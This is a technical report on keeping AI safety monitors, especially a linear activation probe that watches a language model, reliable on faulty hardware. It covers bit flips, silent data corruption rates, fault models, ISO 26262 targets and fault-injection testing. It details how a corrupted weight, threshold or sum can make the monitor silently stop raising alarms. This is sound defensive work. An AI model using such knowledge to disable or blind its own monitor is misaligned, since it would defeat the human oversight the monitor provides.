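# Keeping AI safety monitors reliable on hardware that makes errors

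## What a safety monitor is and how hardware can corrupt it

A safety monitor is a program that observes an AI system while it runs and raises an alarm, or intervenes, when a stated condition holds. Its output for one input or one moment, either alarm or no alarm, is its verdict. Engineers use such programs on machines that can hurt people, and call them by many names. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists safety kernel, checker, guardian agent and safety bag, among others. In that paper, a monitor has two duties, which are to check whether the system violates a safety property and to trigger a corrective action. The paper counts simplicity as one of a monitor's key traits because it makes high reliability attainable.

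Keeping a monitor simple helps prevent programming mistakes but does less to protect it from hardware faults. Bits in memory can flip and circuits can wear out, so even a monitor with flawless code can return the wrong verdict.

### Three monitors

The oldest style of monitor checks a rule. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor tests whether a complicated system satisfies a written specification. If it doesn't, the monitor switches control to a simpler, more conservative controller that engineers could verify by ordinary means. Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* gives an example from NASA work on aircraft that plan their own trajectories, using software too unpredictable to certify. The rule is two inequalities on the relative position and velocity of two aircraft. A planned manoeuvre that satisfies them keeps the aircraft a minimum horizontal distance apart, typically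 five nautical miles.

A rule that short rarely exists for a language model. One alternative is a separate classifier that reads the text, usually a second language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used one to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They attached the user's text to a fixed detection prompt, ran the second model and parsed its reply. This works well but is expensive, and can double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. The second model is also a very large program to keep free of hardware errors, with billions of stored numbers of its own.

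A linear probe is much smaller. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token it computes long lists of internal numbers, its activations. A monitor that takes these as its input is an activation monitor, and the linear probe is the plainest of the family. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant and compares the result with a threshold:

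score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b, with an alarm if score > τ

Here the x's are the activations at one chosen layer for one token, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and τ is the threshold. The weights come from training on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Kramár and colleagues average the weighted sums over all the tokens of a prompt and squash the result into a number between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the threshold. The squashing changes only the threshold's scale.

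From here on, the running example is the probe in the formula, which reads 4,096 activations per token and gives a verdict for every token. At two bytes per weight, it occupies 8 kilobytes. The watched model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only about four thousand multiplications and as many additions per token. Developers like probes because they add so little work. Google DeepMind already runs some more elaborate ones on its Gemini models.

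### From fault to failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech mixes up. Most of the field follows the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is the cause, such as a particle strike on a memory cell. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, such as a weight with the wrong value. A failure is wrong behaviour that somebody outside the system can observe or suffer from. For the probe, the failure that matters most is a missed alarm, which means reporting "no alarm" when the dangerous condition is present.

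The chain from fault to failure can stop at any step. A defective circuit is a dormant fault until a computation uses it. A corrupted weight has no effect on a token whose matching activation is zero, and it does no harm if the program reloads its weights before the error affects a result. A failure can also spread between components, because it acts as a fault on whatever depends on the failed part. If a layer of the watched model delivers wrong activations, the probe receives wrong input even though every circuit it uses is sound.

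How long a fault lasts matters as much as what caused it. This report calls a fault transient if it vanishes at the next load or computation, and persistent if it stays until someone repairs the hardware or reloads the data. Hardware papers often classify faults by physical cause instead. *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on catching processor defects, counts manufacturing defects, ageing and design bugs as permanent and particle strikes as transient. Classifying by cause can mislead when the hardware runs a monitor. If a particle strike flips one bit of a stored weight, this report counts the fault as persistent, because the monitor uses the wrong weight for every later token until the next reload, which may be weeks away on a busy server.

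When a hardware error occurs, the machine may correct it, report that it cannot correct it, or hang. In the remaining harmful cases, it delivers a wrong result with no sign of a fault, so the operator has nothing to react to. This is silent data corruption, which *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (Mu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes as incorrect results without logs, exceptions or error reports. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) running 63 small test programs. Silent corruption was almost as common as visible failure, with about 25,000 cases against 28,000 in which the machine reported an error or hung.

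### Why the position of the flipped bit matters

The simplest error is a bit flip: one binary digit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. How much damage it does depends enormously on which digit. Language models commonly store their numbers in bfloat16, a format of 16 bits, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. For ordinary values the number is

± (1 + fraction/128) × 2^(exponent − 127)

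The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, and its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the leading bit of that field changes it to 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. For 1.0, the exponent field holds 127, and the same flip gives 255, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number" (NaN, the result of undefined operations such as zero times infinity). Because the fraction bits of 1.0 are all zero, the result is infinity. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 1.0 instead gives 1.0078, a change of less than one percent.

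| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes | 1.0 becomes | 2.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | infinity | 0 |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 | 1.008 | 2.016 |

*TrainSDC* (2026), a paper on corruption during training, gives the general rule. With the exponent bits numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), flipping bit j multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the top bit the factor is 2¹²⁸. The rule fails when the flip produces a reserved code, as with 1.0 and 2.0 in the table. Top-bit flips are more dangerous in small weights than in large ones, because every number below 2 in magnitude has a 0 in that bit and becomes far larger when it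 flips, while a larger number shrinks to almost zero.

Experiments on language models agree with the arithmetic. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) flipped bits at each position while training a 60-million-parameter model. Flips in the top three exponent bits produced NaN, and flips in the next two made the model noticeably worse. Flips in the fraction or sign bits had no effect distinguishable from the ordinary variation between runs. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) tested 2,400 single flips in a trained model, Qwen3-8B, in the memory where the model keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens. Damage to the generated text generally rose from the lowest fraction bit to the top exponent bit, with the sign bit in between.

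The older float16 format has only five exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is still far too large for a probe weight. Huang, Di and Li (2026) likewise found in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that particular exponent bits largely determine how severe the corruption is in float16.

The table applies to flipped bits in memory, but not to every kind of fault. Defective logic corrupts values differently. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, about half of all corrupted values became zero, and only one percent became infinite or NaN. Among the remaining corruptions, single-bit flips never made up more than 40 percent, and exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits.

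### Where a fault can strike the probe

If a hardware error changes one weight from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the matching activation on a dangerous token is −0.1, their product is about −1.7 × 10³⁷. The other 4,095 products are too small to matter, whether they add up to 5 or 500, so the score is hugely negative and the probe raises no alarm. On a token where the same activation is positive, the probe raises an alarm whatever the text. Its output now depends only on the sign of that one activation. If the activation is nearly always positive, the flood of alarms reveals the fault within minutes. If it is nearly always negative, the probe almost never raises an alarm, and the fault can go unnoticed.

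Every verdict depends on a single number, the threshold. Flipping the top exponent bit of a threshold of 0.5 changes it to 1.7 × 10³⁸, which no ordinary score exceeds, so the monitor raises no alarms until somebody reloads the program. The same flip turns a threshold of 1.5 into NaN, which also stops the alarms because, under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, no number counts as greater than NaN. The constant b is just as vulnerable, since corruption that raises it causes permanent alarm and corruption that lowers it causes permanent silence.

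Errors in the activations are usually shorter-lived, since the model computes new activations for each token. An error that hits only the copy the probe reads leaves the model unaffected but makes the probe's score wrong. If the error arises inside the model, the model keeps computing with the corrupted value, so in a sense the probe is reading the model's true state. But the probe wasn't trained on such states, so its score means very little.

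A hardware error can also corrupt the running sum, the partial total to which the chip adds each product. GPUs typically hold this sum in a 32-bit format with the same eight exponent bits as bfloat16, so a bit flip can change it just as much. If the sum drops to zero halfway through, the probe loses the evidence collected up to that point. If the final score is zero and the threshold is positive, the probe raises no alarm. This is a concern because zeros were the most common single type of corruption in the GPU simulations. They arose largely because the output memory already held zeros and the faulty chip never wrote to it. In a buffer that a server reuses, the leftover value would presumably be an old score, most likely a harmless one. A NaN anywhere in the sum also prevents an alarm if the programmer wrote the test as "alarm if score > threshold", but it triggers one if the test is "no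 alarm only if score ≤ threshold".

The verdict is a single bit, which can flip even after a perfect calculation. Finally, a fault can disturb the control flow, the order in which the program executes its steps. The loop may stop after 2,000 weights, or the program may skip the comparison or never call the probe. Some of these faults crash the machine, but *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes a neural-network chip for satellites, reports that in the unprotected version of the design, controller faults with a visible effect mostly produced a wrong result and seldom a hang.

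### Why a monitor needs its own treatment

Much of this applies to any program on the same chip, but a monitor's most dangerous wrong output is also its most common correct one. A language model with a badly corrupted weight may produce gibberish, which users would complain about, whereas a probe with a badly corrupted weight may report "no alarm", just as a healthy probe does for nearly every token. Suppose a healthy probe raises one genuine alarm a week on average, at random times. It has about a 37 percent chance of raising none in a given week and about a 5 percent chance of raising none in three weeks, so operators would have to wait through three silent weeks before chance became an unlikely explanation. False alarms can make a fault easier to notice, because if a probe that normally raises twenty a day suddenly raises none, something has probably broken. This check would miss a fault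 that suppresses only some of the genuine alarms.

The closest measurements come from small classifiers that flag malicious software from a processor's event counters. In *Silent Blindness*, Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026) injected faults into models of these classifiers. A linear detector with four counters had only 25 places where a fault could be injected. Of those faults, 28 percent cut the share of malware caught by at least five percentage points, another 44 percent caused many false alarms, and one bit flip reduced detection to zero. In a decision tree, which compares one counter at a time with a stored limit, only 3.9 percent of the faults cut detection by that much, but 51.5 percent had no visible effect on either the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, so a faulty detector's output statistics can look normal. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues calculate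 that noticing a shift of a tenth of a percentage point would take more than 70,000 labelled observations, and a monitor in the field has no labels.

A comparison between four weights and the probe's 4,096 has limits. In the same study, one linear detector became less fragile as it used more counters, and the share of faults that were harmful fell from 46.7 percent with two counters to 18.8 percent with sixteen. Spreading the decision over thousands of weights should help further against moderate errors. It does not help against an error in a weight's top exponent bit, which makes one product outweigh all the others combined. One in every sixteen bits of the probe's weights is a top exponent bit.

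Running the probe on the same GPU as the watched model takes the least extra work, because the activations are already there. But a single defect can then corrupt the model and stop the probe from detecting problems at the same time. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats two things that the safety argument treated as independent. The defects that Tung and colleagues placed in control circuits often ruined between 20 and 75 percent of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks, and a defect that broad could easily affect the monitor's few thousand operations too. Goodloe says that a monitor should ideally share no failure modes with the system it watches, and that physical separation is the easiest way to stop faults from spreading. Separating the probe would mean sending 8 kilobytes of activations per token to a second chip, and the probe would still get wrong inputs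 if the first chip had already corrupted them.

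## Choosing the faults to plan for

No monitor survives every possible fault, so its designers have to specify in advance which ones it should survive. This specification, called the fault model, lists the parts that can fail, how many faults may be present together, how often they occur and how long they last. One line of a fault model for the probe might read: "one flipped bit anywhere in the 8 kilobytes of stored weights, at most once between two reloads, lasting until the next reload". A designer can build a probe to meet this requirement, and a tester can check the result. But a probe that meets it may still fail if two bits flip between reloads, or if the multiplier is broken.

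The hard part is finding numbers. Good ones exist for some causes of faults and hardly any for others.

### Particle strikes

Neutrons from cosmic rays, or alpha particles from a chip's own packaging, can leave enough electric charge in the silicon to flip a bit without damaging the chip. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It happens more often at aircraft altitudes, where there is less air overhead to absorb the radiation.

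The best recent figure comes from a solar storm on 11 November 2025. Weather services in Britain and the Netherlands sent up balloons with radiation sensors, and according to University of Surrey's *World-first UK space weather probes capture biggest solar radiation spike* (2025), radiation at 40,000 feet briefly reached almost ten times its normal level. The team estimates that upsets at the peak could have reached about 60 per hour per gigabyte of memory. (The storm did not cause the Airbus A320 incident of the previous month, for which SIDC's *Single Event Upset* considers a cosmic ray the most plausible cause.)

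The probe's weights fill 8 kilobytes, so at that rate one of their bits would flip about every 2,000 hours, or once in 85 days of uninterrupted storm. A language model with eight billion weights of two bytes each would have about 960 flips an hour. If the operator reloads the probe once a day, the chance of one flip between reloads is about 1.2 percent, and the chance of two independent flips is below one in ten thousand. It is therefore reasonable to assume that particle strikes on something this small flip one bit at a time, although a single particle can sometimes flip bits in neighbouring memory cells together.

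Storms can be much worse than the one in November, whose increase was only around 2 percent of the one in 1956, the largest on record. If upsets grow in proportion, a storm like the 1956 one would cause about 3,000 upsets per hour per gigabyte. This is consistent with the "thousands" that Euronews' *Space storms could put airline passengers at radiation risk, scientists warn* (2026) mentions for extreme scenarios. The probe would then be hit roughly every 40 hours.

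### Processors that compute wrongly

Most monitors will run in data centres, where operators worry more about defective chips. Manufacturers test every chip, but test time costs money, and some defective chips pass. The usual estimate in papers on silent data corruption is that this happens with about one device in a thousand. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, manufacturers aim for 100 defective parts per million in commercial chips and close to zero in chips for cars. One in a thousand is therefore ten times the commercial target. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, 2025) gives the same factor in its title.

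The often-quoted rate of one faulty processor in a thousand rests on rather vague statements. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few "mercurial" cores, meaning processor cores that occasionally compute wrongly, per several thousand machines. Meta reported hundreds of faulty processors in hundreds of thousands of machines. Alibaba's precise measurement is lower, at 3.61 per ten thousand processors, or about one in 2,800. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Alibaba ran 633 test programs on more than a million processors over 32 months, and the manufacturer confirmed every faulty processor reported. The rate varied more than a hundredfold between chip designs, from 0.082 to 9.29 per ten thousand, and newer designs were no better than older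 ones. One in a thousand is therefore close to the rate for Alibaba's worst design but about 120 times the rate for its best.

Even 3.61 per ten thousand is probably the wrong rate for a monitor's fault model. Alibaba caught 90 percent of the faulty processors it found before they entered service. Regular testing afterwards found another 0.348 per ten thousand, or about one in 29,000. A monitor on a well-tested fleet faces a rate closer to the second figure, plus the defects that no test has found. Nobody knows how many of those there are, but Alibaba's services kept encountering corrupted data despite the testing. *ITHICA* hints at how many defects tests can miss. It added checks after individual instructions in existing programs, and these exposed 39 percent more defective servers than the programs' own checks of their final output.

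An average rate also hides how unevenly errors are distributed across processors. Nearly all processors in such a fleet never show the problem, while a defective one may show it constantly. When Wang and colleagues repeated the tests that a processor had failed, errors appeared anywhere from once in 100 minutes to hundreds of times a minute, and in about half of the combinations of processor and test they appeared more than once a minute. A fault model that gives every multiplication the same tiny chance of error is therefore badly wrong. It is better to assume that a chip is either healthy or defective, and that a defective one will err repeatedly. In about half of the faulty processors the defect affected every core, so a backup monitor running on another core of the same processor may be faulty too.

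### Ageing, voltage and timing

Some chips pass every test and start making errors later. Inside a processor, each signal has to reach its destination before the next clock tick. Wear and dips in the supply voltage slow the transistors. Designers leave a margin for this, but if the delay exceeds the margin, the circuit captures an old or half-finished value.

Faults of this kind depend on operating conditions. On one of Alibaba's processors, one test never failed below 59 °C, even over several days, although 59 °C is well within the normal range. In six of the 27 processors that Wang and colleagues studied closely, the error frequency grew exponentially with temperature. One defective core produced errors only while the other cores were busy, because they shared its cooling. A monitor could therefore pass its tests on an idle machine and then fail when traffic is heaviest.

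Researchers disagree about what else triggers these errors. Wang and colleagues found that failing tests used the defective instruction far more intensively than passing ones. *ITHICA*, which studied a larger sample of 100 defective servers, concludes that intensity predicts little and that the sequence of instructions leading up to the defective one matters most. Only one of the servers it analysed produced errors in tests that repeat a single instruction. If *ITHICA* is right, running the probe's multiply-and-add in a loop for an hour is a poor test of whether the chip will compute it correctly during real work.

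This also makes it harder to judge how long a fault lasts. The defect is persistent, remaining until somebody replaces the chip, but its errors come and go. A designer who repeats a computation, gets a different answer and concludes that the fault was transient may be leaving a defective chip in service.

These rates don't apply to an attacker who flips bits deliberately, because the attacker chooses the most damaging bit and the worst moment.

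### What operators have published about GPUs

The probe will usually run on a GPU or another AI accelerator, for which fewer figures are available. Meta (2025) says that accelerators might be less reliable than ordinary processors because they are more complex and report less about their own condition. The most detailed field study, ByteDance's *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 23 GPUs that had silently corrupted data in the company's production clusters.

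Ageing seems to matter more at ByteDance than it did at Alibaba. Only a quarter of the corruption cases were found during testing before deployment. Another quarter appeared within the first two months, and 40 percent after about a year. Once a GPU had begun to make errors, it usually made more of them over time. The sample is small, and ByteDance runs its GPUs very hard, so the timing may differ elsewhere. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that a GPU that passed a test on arrival will stay reliable.

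Temperatures, clock speeds and status registers on the defective GPUs looked the same as on healthy ones, and the memory's count of corrected errors had no relation to the corruption. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective devices. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the exact work that had raised suspicion, some GPUs gave wrong results every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

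One of their tables covers four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication. All four still multiplied correctly in bfloat16 and float16 on their tensor cores, the units that do most of a language model's arithmetic, but three gave wrong results in 32-bit arithmetic on the general-purpose cores. A small weighted sum like the probe's could easily run on those cores, depending on how the programmer writes it. On a GPU with this fault, the model would then work normally while its monitor did not, and users would see nothing odd. Four GPUs are too few to estimate from how common this is, but the fault model should include it.

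The rate of silent corruption can only be estimated roughly. Zheng and colleagues quote Meta's figures for a training run on 16,000 GPUs, in which hardware failed every 2.78 hours and silent corruption accounted for about 1.4 percent of the failures. That is about one case every eight days across the cluster, or one per three million GPU-hours. Google has reported a case every week or two in its clusters of TPUs, the AI chips it designs.

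These are only the cases that somebody noticed. No operator seems to have published the share of GPUs in service that silently corrupt data, which is the number a designer would most like to have. The public figures also come from training, where corruption can show up as a sudden jump in the error that training is meant to reduce. Operators have no such signal when a GPU runs a model that answers users' questions, so they would probably notice fewer cases.

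### What a defective GPU does to the numbers

A fault model must also specify what the wrong values look like. For GPUs, the best evidence is a simulation by Tung and colleagues that took more than three million simulator hours. They simulated the gate-level design of a real data-centre GPU, cut down to two of its processing blocks. In each run, they forced one point in the circuitry to stay at 0 or 1, ran one of their test programs (additions, multiplications and matrix multiplications in various number formats), and compared the output memory bit by bit with that of a fault-free run. To save time, they first excluded faults that a program could never activate, which cut the candidate locations for one typical program from 6,925 to 1,507.

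The silent cases contained about 600 million corrupted values. About 48 percent were ordinary-looking wrong numbers, and nearly all the rest were zeros. A program that checks only for infinities and NaN would miss 99 percent of the corrupted values.

The effect of a defect depends heavily on its location. Defects in control circuits mostly produced zeros, while defects in the arithmetic units and data buffers mostly produced wrong numbers. A defect in an arithmetic unit usually corrupted fewer values than one in a control circuit, but arithmetic units take up most of the chip, so they have more places where a defect can occur.

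Single-bit flips account for at most 40 percent of the ordinary wrong numbers, so fewer than one in five of all corrupted values differs from the correct value by a single bit. On Alibaba's processors, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that 72 to 98 percent of the recurring errors they analysed involved one bit, depending on the number format. The assumption that errors flip a single bit can therefore hold well on one kind of chip and fail on another.

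The corrupted values also formed patterns in memory. A GPU processes values in groups, commonly of 32, and the same circuit tends to handle the same positions in every group, so a defect often corrupted every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth value. If the probe's 4,096 products follow a pattern of sixteen, the defect corrupts the same 256 of them for every token. If those products all became zero, the probe would lose a sixteenth of the terms in its score, but its scores would still be believable.

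All this weakens protection designed for one flipped bit. The simplest kind, a parity bit, records whether a word contains an odd or even number of ones, so it detects one flip but misses two. Standard error-correcting memory corrects one flip and detects two, but with three it may change a correct bit and treat the word as valid. More fundamentally, memory calculates its check bits from whatever value it receives, so if the arithmetic unit produces a wrong score, the memory stores that score with matching check bits. Silent corruption still occurred in the simulated GPU, even though its caches and memory had error-correcting codes.

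Single-bit protection is worth having for stored weights, where particle strikes are the likely cause of errors. It offers little against faults from defective logic. For those faults, the fault model should allow for any wrong value, including zero, in many places at once.

The study covers only permanent defects, and a point stuck at 0 or 1 is a simple stand-in for a circuit that sometimes runs late. Tung and colleagues argue that the effects of other defects would spread through the same wiring and leave similar errors. This is plausible, but they did not simulate those defects. They also do not estimate how many real GPUs have a defect.

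### A fault model for the probe

With these figures, a first fault model for the running example might look like this.

| What fails | Wrong values to expect | How often | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights, constant, threshold | One flipped bit between reloads | In flight, up to about 60 per hour per gigabyte at the November 2025 peak; far fewer on the ground | Until the next reload |
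| Arithmetic on a processor | Usually one flipped bit per wrong result, again and again | About 1 in 29,000 processors after acceptance tests, plus those the tests miss | Until replacement; errors come and go |
| Arithmetic on a GPU | Zeros or several flipped bits, in many products at once | About one noticed case per 3 million GPU-hours; true rate unknown | Until replacement; errors come and go |
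| Control circuits on a GPU | Skipped work, old values left in memory | No separate figure; part of the row above | Until replacement |
| Activations from the watched model | Any of the above, before the probe starts | As for the model's own GPU | One token or many |

The GPU rates are the weakest entries. A careful designer would plan for a higher rate than the published one and check how much the conclusions change. If the monitor is acceptable only when the true rate equals the published one, the design has too little margin.

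### From faults to a requirement

A fault model describes what goes wrong inside the machine. The next step is to list the ways the monitor can fail to protect people, because a requirement has to describe the harm they may suffer.

- **Missed alarm.** This is the failure the monitor exists to prevent.
- **False alarm.** The probe blocks something harmless. One of these is a nuisance, but if there are many, operators start to ignore the monitor or switch it off, and then the danger is the same as with missed alarms.
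- **Crash.** No verdict arrives at all. How dangerous that is depends on whether the surrounding system then blocks the model or lets it carry on.
- **Late verdict.** The answer is right but comes after the model has already sent the email or run the command. This can happen on real hardware: one of ByteDance's defective GPUs took 50 times as long as it should for a 64-bit calculation, and got it wrong as well.
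- **Verdict stuck at one value.** The probe gives the same answer whatever it reads, and operators are much slower to notice a constant "no alarm" than a constant "alarm".

A requirement then sets a limit on each of these. Carmakers have done this for years under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles (second edition, 2018). The standard doesn't cover a probe in a data centre, but its method can be applied there too. It sorts hazards into four levels, A to D, by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could still control it. For the upper three levels, it gives numerical targets for random hardware failures.

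| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Faults that can cause harm on their own: share covered | Hidden faults: share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | below 10⁻⁷ | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| C | below 10⁻⁷ | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| D | below 10⁻⁸ | at least 99% | at least 90% |

Some of the targets for B and C are recommendations. A fault counts as covered if it is harmless or if something catches it in time, and the shares are weighted by how often each fault occurs. The standard also grades individual checks by their detection coverage, with 60 percent as low, 90 as medium and 99 as high.

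The published GPU figure, one noticed case per three million hours, is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is three times the limit for level C and thirty times the limit for level D. If every such case disabled the probe, a check with medium coverage would reduce the rate to 3 × 10⁻⁸, low enough for C, and one with high coverage would reduce it to 3 × 10⁻⁹, low enough for D. The true rate could be lower because most defects in a GPU will never affect the probe's few thousand operations, or higher because the published figure excludes cases that nobody noticed. A claim of 99 percent coverage also needs good evidence, because ByteDance's standard stress tests found fewer than 40 percent of the defective GPUs.

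The last column of the table matters most for a monitor. ISO 26262 treats a broken safety mechanism as a hidden fault, which does harm only when a second fault occurs that the mechanism should have caught. The standard lets designers ignore combinations of more than two independent faults unless their own analysis shows that these matter. Its targets for hidden faults are less strict because the second fault in a car is usually rare, but a language model may behave dangerously much more often than a brake controller breaks. If a probe should raise one alarm per week on average, a probe stuck at "no alarm" will miss about one each week. If the operator discovers the problem within an hour, the chance of a missed alarm in that hour is only about 0.6 percent. A monitor's requirement should therefore limit both how often the monitor may break and how long it may stay broken before someone discovers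 it.

Newer documents address AI directly but don't change these numbers. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, discusses using AI inside safety functions and using conventional safety functions to supervise AI systems. It describes methods but sets no binding requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It addresses both random hardware errors in AI components and a problem that older standards hardly considered, which is that a model can give a bad answer on hardware that works perfectly. Designers still use ISO 26262 for the failure rates.

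None of these standards sets a level for a probe on a language model, so the operator has to decide how many missed alarms are tolerable based on the harm one could do. For the running example, the operator could require that hardware faults cause fewer than one missed alarm per 100 million hours of operation, that a verdict taking longer than 50 milliseconds count as missing, and that the system detect a stopped or stuck probe within an hour. An operator running 10,000 copies could still expect a missed alarm about every fourteen months at the first limit, although that limit looks extremely strict for a single probe.

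## Measuring what a fault does to the monitor

To check whether the probe stays within its limit on missed alarms, a designer needs to know what share of the faults in the fault model would make it miss an alarm. The standard way to measure this is fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce errors and compare the results with those of an undisturbed run. A planned series of these tests is called a campaign.

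The size of the campaign depends on the fault rate. The requirement for the running example allows one missed alarm per 100 million hours. If a GPU silently corrupts data once in three million hours, as the published figure suggests, then at most 3 percent of these corruptions may cause a missed alarm. This assumes the operator finds each faulty chip before it causes a second missed alarm. If the true fault rate is a hundred times higher, the limit drops to 3 in 10,000, and showing that the monitor meets it takes far more tests.

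### Where to inject the errors

Testers can inject errors into a simulated circuit, into the instructions of a running program, or directly into the numbers of a neural network.

| Level | What the tester changes | What it captures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | A signal or storage cell in a simulated chip | Broken control logic, many wrong values at once | Extremely slow; requires the chip's design |
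| Instruction | A register, while the program runs on a real chip | Wrong arithmetic, wrong memory addresses, crashes | Slow; the tester must assume how the register goes wrong |
| Network | A weight or an activation | How a wrong number affects the verdict | Misses crashes, wrong addresses and skipped steps |

Circuit simulation is slow even for small programs, as the gate-level GPU study showed, and *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) considers it impractical for networks with more than ten million parameters. It also requires the chip's design, which is usually secret for the newest GPUs, as Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*. The probe has only 4,096 weights, so a designer with access to a chip's design could simulate the probe's own calculation, though not the watched model's.

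To inject faults at the instruction level, Chai and colleagues used an extended version of NVBitFI, a tool that records which instructions a program executes on the GPU, picks one at random, and flips a bit in a register that the instruction reads. The program runs on real hardware, but the tool slows it down greatly. Summarising a single passage of text took trillions of instructions, so they tested each task on just one input.

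Changing weights and activations takes much less computation. The tool Huang and colleagues built for this adds only about 10 to 15 percent to a language model's running time. Single bit flips in weights are therefore a popular test, but the results overstate the real risk if error-correcting memory would have repaired the flip before the probe read the weight. They understate it if the more likely fault is a defective circuit that sets hundreds of products to zero, or a program that never calls the probe.

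The remedy is to test each row of the fault model. For stored weights, the tester flips single bits. For GPU arithmetic, the tester might set every sixteenth product to zero or replace a group of products with arbitrary values. For control circuits, the tester can stop the loop early, skip the comparison or return the score of an earlier token. The tester can inject all of these faults in ordinary software, without a circuit simulator, but has to guess how often each one happens.

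The duration of the fault matters too. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) kept each of 500 sets of weight errors in place for 1,000 images but drew new activation errors for every image. To save time, it injected errors only into the sign and exponent, which are nine of the 32 bits in each number. A tester who does this has to scale the result to all 32 bits. If 10 percent of those flips do harm and flips in the other 23 bits do none, a flip in a randomly chosen bit has a 2.8 percent chance of doing harm.

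### Comparing the faulty run with the healthy one

Each input goes through the monitor twice, once with the fault and once without. Everything else has to stay the same, which is hard to ensure with a language model. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) found that processing requests in different batches changed 11 percent of a model's answers to programming problems, even without a fault. They therefore checked that two fault-free passes gave identical outputs. They also flipped a few top exponent bits, which should wreck the output, to confirm that their injected faults were taking effect.

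The tester can record the watched model's activations once and replay them to test faults in the probe, but must run the model again to test faults in the model itself.

The tester then sorts the outcome for each input:

- **No effect:** the verdict is the same as in the healthy run.
- **Reported crash:** the program stops with an error message, or the score is visibly invalid. A run that hangs also belongs here if a timeout catches it.
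- **False alarm:** the healthy probe was silent on a harmless input, and the faulty one raises an alarm.
- **Missed alarm:** the healthy probe raised an alarm on a dangerous input, and the faulty one doesn't.

Sorting by input is important because one fault can cause missed alarms on some tokens and false alarms on others, which can cancel out in an average. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) found that the usual average score for object detectors was either too sensitive to faults or not sensitive enough. An image-by-image count showed that a single flip made the detector lose more than 30 percent of its correct detections in 0.7 percent of the images.

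### Testing every bit of the probe's weights

The probe is small enough to test every possible flip in its weights. If a flip changes weight wᵢ to wᵢ′, only one product changes, so the new score is

new score = old score + (wᵢ′ − wᵢ)xᵢ

The probe has 65,536 weight bits. Testing all of them on 10,000 recorded tokens takes about 655 million of these small updates, which a modern computer can do in seconds.

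The formula also shows which flips can suppress an alarm. Suppose the healthy score on a dangerous token is above the threshold by a margin m. The alarm disappears if a flip lowers the score by at least m. If the product wᵢxᵢ is positive, a single flip can lower the score by at most twice that product, which happens when the sign flips. If the product is negative, flipping the top exponent bit usually makes it so negative that the score drops below the threshold for any realistic m.

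If about half of the products on a dangerous token are negative and all weights are smaller than 2, roughly one in 32 possible flips (about 3 percent) suppresses the alarm on that token, however high the healthy probe's score was. This estimate is calculated, not measured, and a real probe may have a different share of negative products.

### What experiments on language models found

Chai and colleagues tested six fairly small language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Llama 3.2 model with 3.2 billion. They injected one to eight bit flips into each of 4,000 runs per model. On average, 21.7 percent of runs crashed or gave a changed output with one flip, rising to 85.6 percent with eight.

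Most of these failures were crashes, and more than 90 percent of the crashes had an identifiable cause, such as a memory address outside the permitted range. In a separate analysis of 200 silent corruptions, 89 percent came from wrong numbers and 11 percent from wrong addresses, which made the program read or write the wrong place in memory without crashing. A campaign that only changes weights would miss the crashes and the address errors.

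Chai and colleagues flipped bits at ten positions in the GPU's 32-bit registers, with 500 runs for each position. The position of the flipped bit affected silent corruption much more than it affected crashes.

| Position of the flipped bit | Runs that crashed | Runs with silently changed output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | mostly 10–20% | below 1% |
| 16 to 28 | 17–33% | 0.3–1.15% |
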